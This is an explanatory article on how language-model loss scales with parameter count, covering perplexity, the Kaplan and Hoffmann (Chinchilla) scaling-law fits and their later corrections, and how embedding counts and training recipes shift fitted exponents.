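# How language-model loss varies with model size, and what the differences show

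## What is being measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Researchers train families of these models, from very small ones to ones with many billions of adjustable numbers, and measure how well each predicts text that was not in its training data. The prediction error falls as the models grow, smoothly enough that simple equations, called scaling laws, fit it over a very wide range of sizes. Within a passage, the error is also lower on average for a word with a thousand words before it than for one near the start. Researchers compare small and large models on both measures to try to work out what the extra size improves.

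### From probabilities to loss

Models work on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) gives a toy model with four candidates for the next token after "So long and thanks for": "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. A real model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and the probabilities always sum to 1.

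To score a prediction, one looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and takes −ln p, the negative of its natural logarithm. This is the loss on that token. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The true token then joins the context, whatever the model had favoured, and the model predicts the one after it. A bad guess therefore costs something once and does not derail the rest of the passage. For a text of n tokens the loss is the average

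L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where each p is the probability of the correct token given everything before it. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to three correct tokens.

| Correct token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| Third | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| Average | | 2.30 | 3.32 |

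Loss calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token.

The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. The three probabilities multiply to 0.001, whose cube root is 0.1, and −ln 0.1 is the 2.30 in the bottom row. Their ordinary mean, about 0.21, does not determine the loss. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or one divided by the geometric mean. Here the perplexity is 10, so the model does as well, on average, as one choosing evenly among ten tokens each time.

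Differences between models often look small on this scale. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean probability of the correct token is multiplied by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5%. In the example, it would rise from 0.1 to about 0.11, and perplexity would fall from 10 to 9.05. The increases multiply across tokens, so over 1,000 tokens the better model gives the whole passage a probability about 10^43 times higher.

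The same drop in average loss can also come from different changes in the predictions. A model could reduce the loss on each of the three tokens by 0.1 nats, or leave the first two unchanged and raise the probability of the third from 0.02 to 0.027. We therefore can't tell from the average alone which predictions improved.

### Why the text must be new

A model with enough capacity can store passages it trained on and assign their tokens probabilities near 1, so its loss on those passages would be a poor measure of how it handles other text. Researchers therefore keep some text out of training and compute the loss on that. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, an earlier chapter of the same book, warn that if test sentences slip into the training set, the model gives them artificially high probabilities and scores better than it should. Testing repeatedly on the same set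 causes a subtler problem, because developers start to tune their models to its quirks.

A common exception is to use the smoothed loss recorded during training, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) did in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their models never got through the whole corpus, so each batch was new to the model and its loss could stand in for loss on held-out text. This substitution stops working once a model trains repeatedly on the same text.

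Jurafsky and Martin note that models with lower loss usually do better on tasks such as speech recognition and translation, but that an improvement in perplexity does not guarantee an improvement on the task.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's size is its parameter count, N, the number of weights that training adjusts. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers in which each position in the text can use information from earlier positions.

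Groups differ on whether a model's parameter count should include its embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and back. A transformer with two layers, vectors of 128 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has 6.4 million parameters in its token embeddings and about 0.4 million elsewhere, by the usual approximation (12 times the number of layers times the square of the vector length). With 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, the embeddings add only about 5% to a count of 1.5 billion. The choice can therefore move a small model far along the horizontal axis of a plot while barely moving a large one.

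The amount of text a model processes in training, D, is a count of tokens. Together N and D fix the approximate cost of training. Running a model forward over one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is

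C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their predictions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Its predecessor, Gopher, has 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Two models can use nearly the same amount of compute and differ fourfold in size, so a comparison by parameter count needs to include how many tokens each model was trained on.

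### Power laws and the floor beneath them

The equations that people fit to loss are mostly power laws. In the simplest version

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where N_c is a fitted constant and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying N by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^−α, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln L = α ln N_c − α ln N

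which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Hence the familiar picture, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, also gives, of loss as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.

The line is straight only if the loss is heading for zero, and for human language it cannot be. Go back to "So long and thanks for", and suppose that people really did continue it with those four words in exactly those proportions. A perfect model would give exactly those probabilities, and it would still average 1.21 nats at that point, because the writer's choice is open. Information theorists call this leftover uncertainty the entropy of the text. To allow for it, many fits add a constant:

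L(N) = E + (N_c / N)^α

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used "irreducible loss" for the constant E and "reducible loss" for the part that keeps shrinking. They interpreted E as an estimate of the entropy of the data, and the reducible loss as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

The invented example below shows the effect of the constant. Both columns start at 4 nats and use an exponent of 0.1, but the right-hand column has a floor of 1.5 nats.

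| Parameters | Loss with no constant | Loss with E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 million | 3.18 | 3.49 |
| 100 million | 2.52 | 3.08 |
| 1 billion | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 10 billion | 1.59 | 2.50 |

In the middle column, each step multiplies the loss by 0.79. In the right column, the factor rises from 0.87 to 0.91, so the curve gradually flattens on logarithmic axes. Subtracting 1.5 from every entry in that column makes the curve straight, which is why Henighan and colleagues plotted the reducible loss. But the bend is easy to miss. Someone with only the first three rows of the right column could fit a straight line to them fairly well, and would report an exponent of about 0.06 instead of the true 0.1.

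So E is an extrapolation, and reading it as entropy assumes that a transformer of unlimited size, with unlimited data, could match the true probabilities exactly. Henighan and colleagues fitted a floor of about 3.12 nats per token for images of 8 by 8 pixels, but they could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even from the largest models of 2020.

### Two plots

The first of the two plots shows average loss on held-out text against parameter count, with parameter count on a logarithmic axis. Each point is one trained model, and larger models have lower loss.

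Forecasters care about this kind of curve because, if the trend holds, a developer can use cheaper small models to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. The curve also helps the developer decide how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens, which Weng puts at the core of the subject. Forecasters also use loss to judge whether progress is slowing. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on held-out code from its own codebase before any later training for chat or other uses. Raschka (2026) took the figures as evidence for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the figures, with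 loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They plotted loss against release date, and successive releases can differ in data and training methods as well as in size, so the steeper slope does not by itself show what larger models do better.

The second plot breaks the average loss down by position in the text. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Both plots come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which mostly used a window of 1,024 tokens. Every token in the window has a position T, counted from the start, and the model predicts the token at position T from the T − 1 tokens before it. The per-position loss is the loss at one position, averaged over many sequences. The horizontal axis of the plot shows position, and each model size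 has its own line. The average of all the points on a line is that model's single point on the first plot.

The lines slope downwards because earlier text narrows down what can follow. Much simpler models show the same effect. Jurafsky and Martin trained three on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million more. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, one that used the previous word reached 170, and one that used the previous two reached 109. The first word of context therefore reduced the loss by 1.73 nats per word, and the second by a little under half a nat. Part of this effect is a property of language, not of any particular model. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes that the entropy of the next token falls as a power law with the length of the preceding text.

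People use the second plot to see the distance between the lines. A larger model might predict better because it learned more facts and phrases in training, so it can complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" without help from the surrounding text. Or it might make better use of the preceding text, for instance by predicting that a character's name or an odd format from the previous page will appear again.

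In principle, greater knowledge and better use of context affect loss differently across token positions. Suppose a small model has a loss of 4.0 nats at position 10 and 3.0 at position 500. A larger model with losses of 3.5 and 2.5 is half a nat ahead at both positions, which looks like greater knowledge. If its losses are instead 3.9 and 2.5, its lead grows from 0.1 to 0.5 nats, which looks like better use of context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reduces each model's loss curve to a single number, the in-context learning score, which compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens.

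The inference is less certain than the example makes it look. By position 10 a model has already read nine tokens, and a model that uses context well can gain a lot from them. Stored knowledge may help only once the topic is clear, in which case its effect would appear at later positions. The two groups that studied early tokens leaned toward different explanations. Kaplan and colleagues took the faster improvement of larger models over these tokens as a sign that they need less context to detect a pattern. Olsson and colleagues suggested that part of the early lead might come from greater knowledge of the world, which leaves a large model with less to learn from the context.

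## The curve of loss against parameter count

Errors can enter a curve of loss against size at several points between planning the models and fitting the equation. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the process into four stages. Researchers first design a recipe, which sets the architecture, data and training settings for each size. They then train the models, evaluate them all on the same text, and fit an equation to the results. Some groups add a fifth stage, testing the equation on sizes they left out of the fit.

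### From training runs to a curve

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, so the largest was about two million times the size of the smallest. They used WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It contains about 23 billion tokens, and they set aside 660 million of these for testing. A standard run had 250,000 training steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This comes to 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the collection.

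The same 1.5 billion parameters can go into many narrow layers or a few wide ones. If shape mattered a great deal, a plot of loss against parameter count would be a scatter of points, so Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape while holding the count fixed. A model with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600. Depth appeared to matter a lot when the count included embeddings, but once they were excluded, models of different depths fell on a single line, apart from those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

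The same models had a higher loss on books, Wikipedia and general web pages than on the original test set. The gap was roughly constant, and the loss fell with size at nearly the same rate, so the slope is not specific to one test set. The random choices made at the start of training change the final loss by about 0.02 nats, so a difference of that size between two single runs is weak evidence of an effect of parameter count.

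Researchers fit an equation by searching for the constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses using the Huber loss, an error measure that gives less weight to outliers than squared error does. Such a search can settle on constants that no small change improves, even though better ones exist, so they started it from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

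Searching from many starting points can still miss the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran a similar search from 3,125 starting points on four published sets of runs, then used a slower method that can prove how low the error can go. The usual search left an error between 2% and 180% above the minimum. They also found that very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well but give diverging predictions for models larger than those in the runs.

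### Kaplan's straight line

For models trained close to convergence, the point where further training hardly lowers the loss, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N excludes embeddings. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. The large constant is the size at which the formula reaches a loss of exactly 1 nat, 88 trillion parameters. It has no deeper meaning, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, because a different vocabulary or way of splitting text into tokens would change it.

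In the formula, loss approaches zero as parameter count grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the actual loss had to level off above zero, but they saw no sign of this in their largest models.

They fitted a second formula for models with a limited amount of text:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. Here D is the size of the collection. Models could pass over it repeatedly, and training stopped when the loss on the test text stopped improving. If D is unlimited, the second term inside the brackets disappears and a power law in N is left, with the same exponent as before and a slightly different constant. If N is unlimited, a power law in D is left. Kaplan and colleagues chose the form partly to get these two limits right. By their estimate, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to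 avoid a penalty from overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training text that do not carry over to new text.

The formula fit the results well except on the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. A model went through that dataset in 40 training steps and began to overfit very early.

### Hoffmann's floor, and a correction

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They counted embeddings in N, and their D is the number of tokens a model processed. They fitted

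L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The three terms add up to the loss. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. The size term is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters, and the data term is the further loss a real model has because its training was finite. Theoretical results for simpler cases suggested exponents of about one half for the size and data terms. The measured exponents were lower, so adding parameters or tokens reduced the loss more slowly than those results implied.

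The formula became the standard one, but the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to repeat the fit and did not have the data, so they recovered it from a figure. They read the position of each point from the file and converted its colour into a loss, to an accuracy of about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five with unusually high loss and very few tokens per parameter, and fitted the same equation to the other 240:

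L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The published formula fitted these runs badly for two reasons, one of which was rounding. The source file of the original paper gave β as 0.2849, but the text gave it as 0.28. Because this exponent applies to a very large number, the rounding raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens, from 0.30 to 0.34 nats.

The other problem was that the search stopped before it reached the best constants, because Hoffmann and colleagues, with the settings they used, had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed the mistake. The mistake also explained a suspiciously narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about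 600,000 training runs.

The faulty constants implied that a model the size of Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20, a ratio the paper's two other methods supported, and the refit also gives about 20.

The table works out all three formulas with unlimited data, so only the size term and any floor remain.

| Parameters | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
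|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.46 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 1.85 | 1.98 |

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups tested on different text and divided it into tokens differently, so the first row doesn't show that Hoffmann's 100-million-parameter model predicts better than Kaplan's. A tokenizer that produces longer pieces leaves fewer predictions to make, each harder, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole passage equally well. The parameter counts also differ in whether they include embeddings.

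In Kaplan's column, the loss falls by 0.45 nats over the first tenfold increase in parameters and by 0.38 over the second. In Hoffmann's, it falls by 0.42 and then by only 0.19, because most of the loss remaining at a billion parameters is the floor, which adding parameters cannot reduce. Kaplan's value for 10 billion parameters is an extrapolation from runs that stopped at 1.5 billion, whereas 10 billion is within the range of Hoffmann's runs.

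The correction raised every entry by 0.13 to 0.15 nats, mostly by raising E, but changed the gaps between sizes by less than 0.02 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues found statistically significant differences in E and β, but not in A or α. The error therefore weakens arguments about the loss floor, E, more than arguments about how much a larger model gains.

### How the floor changes the exponent

Kaplan et al. (2020) report an exponent of 0.076 for the fall in loss with parameter count, and Hoffmann et al. (2022) report 0.34. Much of this more than fourfold difference could come from E, a constant in Hoffmann's formula for the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Kaplan's formula has no such constant, so its exponent is fitted to the whole loss, including the part that Hoffmann's formula assigns to E.

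A straight-line fit to a loss with a floor gives too low an exponent, because only the part above the floor shrinks. At any point on the curve, with unlimited data, the slope that one would measure is

apparent exponent = α × (L − E) / L

In the refitted formula, α is 0.348. At 100 million parameters, 30% of the loss lies above the floor, so the apparent exponent is 0.106. At 1 billion parameters, the share is 16% and the apparent exponent is 0.057, and at 10 billion they are 8% and 0.028. A straight line fitted across these sizes would have an intermediate slope, and Kaplan's 0.076 is within that range. The groups' recipes differ in other ways, so this does not show that the floor accounts for the whole gap between the two exponents.

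In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted a power law, with and without a constant floor, to the losses of six models from Pythia, an openly released family whose members were all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large. They expect the same effect on the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language in 2020, which also came from a fit without a floor.

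Including E creates another difficulty, because researchers must estimate E and the exponent from the same points. Over a limited range, a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly towards a high floor. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, showed how much the estimates can change. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, far more than usual. They then fitted Hoffmann's formula several times, adding longer runs each time.

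| Runs in the fit | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.45 |

The text and architecture were the same in every row, so the text's unpredictability did not change. Yet the estimated floor, E, rose from 0.17 to 1.45 nats between the first row and the last, and the size exponent more than doubled. An exponent from one of these fits has little meaning without the E estimated alongside it.

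### Whether size and data act separately

Hoffmann's formula makes the strong assumption that model size and data have additive effects on loss, meaning they do not interact. If two models have trained on the same number of tokens, E and the data term cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other, so the difference depends only on the models' sizes. With the refitted constants, the predicted loss of a 1-billion-parameter model is 0.44 nats lower than that of a 100-million-parameter model, whether both have trained on 1 billion tokens or 1 trillion.

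Kaplan's joint formula implies a different result because its outer exponent applies to the sum of the two terms. For the same two sizes, it gives the following losses.

| Text available | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2.96 | 2.79 | 0.16 |
| 22 billion tokens | 2.77 | 2.37 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.76 | 2.32 | 0.44 |

When trained on only a billion tokens, the larger model loses most of its advantage because it can't make good use of its extra capacity. The smaller model gains almost nothing from training beyond 22 billion tokens, because by then its size limits it.

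This formula describes models trained repeatedly on a fixed collection of text until they start to overfit, while Hoffmann's describes training in which nearly all the text is new. Kaplan and colleagues used another formula for their models partway through training on plentiful text, which just adds a size term to a term for the number of steps. So their work does not settle whether size and data interact when models train on the text only once.

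Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, put the question to a direct test. They proposed a law with one additional constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's additive law. If E is 0 and β is 1, it has the form of Kaplan's joint formula. If k is between 0 and 1, the gap in loss between two model sizes grows with data, because a curve such as x^0.4 is steepest near zero. More data shrinks the sum in the brackets, which moves both models to a steeper part of the curve, where the same difference in the size term produces a larger difference in loss.

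Before fitting the law, they looked for an interaction between model size and data without assuming any formula. They used two large grids of runs in which size and data vary independently. One, Farseer, came from another group and has 404 combinations, with 25 sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The other was their own and has 134. On the Farseer grid, they compared neighbouring runs to estimate how much the benefit of extra parameters changes as the amount of data increases. An additive law requires this change to be zero everywhere. The estimates were non-zero across the whole grid, and most indicated that extra parameters help more when there is more data.

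The additive law's errors also varied systematically, from small in the middle of the grid to as much as several percent at the corners, where a model had far too much or too little data for its size. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to all but the largest models and compared their predictions for those. The average error fell from 1.48% with the additive law to 0.47% with the coupled one on the Farseer grid, and from 0.83% to 0.39% on their own grid. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

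These results also show why it is useful to test a law on whole model sizes left out of the fit. The additive law had looked nearly perfect when tested on runs removed at random from inside the two grids, where it explained more than 99% of the variation in loss.

Support came from a separate set of models that Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained for OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded European consortium that develops language models. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* covers six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including embeddings. For each size and amount of data, the researchers tried many combinations of learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) and batch size (how much text each step uses), and kept the lowest loss. Without this tuning, poor settings at some sizes could look like an interaction. They left the 1.7-billion-parameter model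 out of the fit. The root-mean-square error in predicting its losses was 0.0174 for the additive law and 0.0056 for the coupled law. Their k was about 0.41.

The case is weaker on Hoffmann's own runs. Videau and colleagues obtained a k of 0.77 there, much closer to additive, and the coupled law had a slightly larger error than the additive law when predicting the largest size (1.28% against 1.16%). They suggest that differences in learning rates and batch sizes may partly explain why the interaction is strong in some collections of runs and weak in others. Barkeshli and colleagues did find signs of an interaction in Hoffmann's runs. When they fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the additive law allows only one value. Their curves had about a sixth of the error but used many more constants.

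It seems safest to treat the interaction as real and its strength as dependent on the training recipe. Hoffmann's formula then still describes models trained on a typical amount of data for their size well, but it is unreliable for a small model trained for a very long time. Sardana and colleagues had run into this problem earlier, when none of their additive fits could match the longest runs of their 150-million-parameter model.

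The coupled law also makes the floor, E, harder to interpret. Its falling part shrinks more slowly at large sizes than Hoffmann's does, so it can reproduce some of the bend that the additive law attributes to E. The estimate of E therefore drops, from 1.42 to 1.03 in the OpenEuroLLM fits, from 1.75 to 1.14 on Videau's own grid, and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. Videau and colleagues do not conclude from the last figure that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off and show how much of it was permanent. The same caution applies to Hoffmann's 1.69 and the refitted 1.82, both of which people have read as measurements of the entropy of text.

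### Three curves with one name

Papers use "loss against size" for at least three different curves, which answer different questions.

Kaplan's straight line is meant to describe models trained to convergence, so it shows the loss that a given number of parameters could reach if training were not the limit. Real runs only approach that loss, so the line is partly an extrapolation. It corresponds to Hoffmann's formula without the data term.

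Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so size is the main thing that varies. This is the most direct way to see what more parameters do, but an equal-data curve levels off above E, because adding parameters cannot make up for the missing text. With the refitted constants, models trained on 300 billion tokens approach 1.95 nats, while E is 1.82. If size and data interact, the steepness of the curve also depends on the amount of data used. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore wrote the exponent with a subscript D. In their two-layer models, it varied between 0.29 and 0.46 depending on the amount of data.

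Each point on a compute-optimal curve shows the model size that achieves the lowest loss for a given compute budget. To find these points, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of several sizes at each. With compute fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. As size increases, the loss therefore falls to a minimum and then rises, because the larger models have too few training tokens for their size. The compute-optimal curve joins these minimums.

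The refitted formula shows roughly how much the choice matters. In the last column, each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio according to Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Parameters | Unlimited data | 300 billion tokens each | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.61 | 2.74 | 3.44 |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 1.98 | 2.11 | 2.13 |

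From the top row to the bottom, the loss falls by 0.64 nats both with unlimited data and with equal data, because the law is additive. With 20 tokens per parameter, it falls by 1.31 nats. The 10-billion-parameter model in that column was trained on a hundred times as many tokens as the smallest one, and about half of the drop comes from those extra tokens rather than from the added parameters. The column also depends on the rule for dividing compute between size and data, and Kaplan and Hoffmann arrived at different rules.

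## What must be equal before two model sizes can be compared

Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues gave rules for dividing compute between model size and training tokens that lead to very different models. With a hundred times more compute, the best model under Kaplan's rule is about 29 times larger and is trained on 3.5 times as many tokens. Under Hoffmann's rule, both grow tenfold. Much of the disagreement arose because, across the models each group compared, other factors changed along with size, or should have changed and did not. The same factors can distort any plot of loss against size.

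### Counting the parameters

Embeddings account for most of the parameters in a very small transformer but few of those in a large one. The table gives the embedding and non-embedding parameters for five model shapes, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Layers | Vector length | Outside embeddings | In embeddings | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 0.39 million | 3.2 million | 89% |
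| 2 | 128 | 0.39 million | 6.4 million | 94% |
| 12 | 768 | 85 million | 39 million | 31% |
| 36 | 1,280 | 708 million | 64 million | 8% |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1,475 million | 80 million | 5% |

The first two rows help explain why Kaplan and colleagues got a clean trend only when they left out the embeddings. These two models have the same number of parameters outside their embeddings, but the deep one has 3.6 million in total and the shallow one has 6.8 million. If their losses are similar, a plot of loss against total parameters makes depth appear to matter more than it does, because the shallow model has nearly twice as many parameters at about the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the embedding matrix could probably be smaller without harm.

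Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, instead recommend counting all parameters, including embeddings. They cite evidence that embeddings store meaningful properties of language, and see no reason to treat them as only a translation between tokens and vectors. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, counted the output layer, which requires a large multiplication for every token, but not the input table, where the model only looks up one row.

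The choice of count changes how much two models seem to differ in size. The next table applies all three counts to the smallest and largest models that Porian and colleagues trained. These models have separate input and output embeddings.

| What the count includes | Smallest model | Largest model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 0.33 million | 826 million | 2,500 |
| Output layer only | 5.2 million | 902 million | 174 |
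| Both | 10 million | 978 million | 98 |

The drop in loss between the two models is the same in every row, but on logarithmic axes the line joining them is 1.7 times as steep in the last row as in the first, because the same drop occurs over a shorter horizontal distance. An exponent from a study that excludes embeddings therefore can't be compared directly with one from a study that includes them, at least when the fit includes small models. Above a few billion parameters, the choice hardly matters. Papers can avoid the problem by publishing both counts, or the layers, vector length and vocabulary needed to calculate them.

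### The training recipe and the dispute over the best size

The learning rate usually rises from near zero at the start of a training run, which is called warm-up, and falls again at the end, which is called decay. The best settings depend on the model and on the length of the run. According to the formula that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted to the OpenEuroLLM models, the best learning rate for a model with 1.7 billion parameters is about 22% of the best rate for one with 48 million, if both train on the same number of tokens. The best batch size nearly triples when the number of tokens grows tenfold. Using the same settings for all sizes is therefore likely to suit some of them better than others.

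Training settings that suit some runs better than others are central to the dispute over how fast the best model size grows with compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, the best size grew as compute to the power 0.88. They knew that their fixed batch size was inefficient, and correcting for it by calculation gave 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.50. They suspected that the learning-rate decay explained the difference, because Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run and read off the losses for smaller budgets partway through, before the rate had fallen much. Hoffmann's group showed that a decay schedule poorly matched to the length of training raises the loss, but not that it changes which size is best.

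Porian and colleagues tested this by imitating Kaplan's set-up and then correcting it step by step. They analysed more than 900 runs across 16 model sizes and two collections of web text. OpenWebText2 resembles the text Kaplan's group used, and RefinedWeb is closer to Hoffmann's.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
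| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned by size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Leaving out the output layer understates the size of the study's smallest model by 94%, but that of its largest by only 8%. Estimated compute is proportional to the parameter count, so it is understated by the same percentages. On logarithmic axes, this stretches the ranges of model sizes and compute budgets by equal amounts, which raises the slope of size against budget towards 1.

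The second correction is to the warm-up, which lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model in Kaplan's set-up. At small compute budgets, the best run would otherwise have used about that much text or less. Runs needed extra tokens to finish the warm-up, which left less compute for parameters. Once budgets were large enough to finish it, the best number of tokens rose only slowly, and most of the additional compute went into model size. The best size was therefore too small at low budgets and grew too fast as compute increased. Porian and colleagues instead made the warm-up last for as many tokens as the model had parameters.

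Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann's group had suspected, made little difference. Kaplan's schedule covered 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used at most 10 billion, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Giving every run its own full decay lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Kaplan's batches held about 524,000 tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. In their last step, Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model. Batches ranged from 20 sequences for the smallest model to 640 for the largest. They also adjusted how far back the training algorithm averages over past steps, because small batches need a longer average. With these changes, they matched Hoffmann's exponent while keeping each model's learning rate constant throughout training, so learning-rate decay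 can't be necessary for Hoffmann's result.

Pearce and Song reached a simpler explanation, mostly with algebra. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, the parameters outside the embeddings increase with the cube of the vector length, while the embeddings increase only in proportion to it. The total is then

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. From the shapes of Hoffmann's models they estimated ω at 47,491, which makes the two parts equal at about 10 million parameters each. They put this expression into Hoffmann's loss formula and worked out the best N for each budget. The result is a curve, not a power law, but someone who fits a power law to a limited range of it will still get an exponent. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes and got 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the published ones, although the formula they started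 from implies about 0.5 when N includes everything.

They also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. The exponent was 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not. Changing the learning-rate schedule had less effect. The exponent was 0.58 with one learning rate for all sizes and no decay, and choosing the best rate for each size lowered it to 0.49. Adding a separate decay for each of six budgets left it at 0.49.

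In January 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues reported a result that favours the simpler explanation. Their transformers had only two layers and a context window of 100 tokens. The exponent for model size was 0.74 when they left embeddings out of the parameter count, similar to Kaplan's, but size and data grew at nearly the same rate when they included them, as Hoffmann's group had found. They got both results with the same kind of schedule, though they allow that the schedule may matter more in deeper models. The match with Kaplan is rougher than the 0.74 suggests, because the exponents for size and data should add up to about 1 and theirs add up to 1.13.

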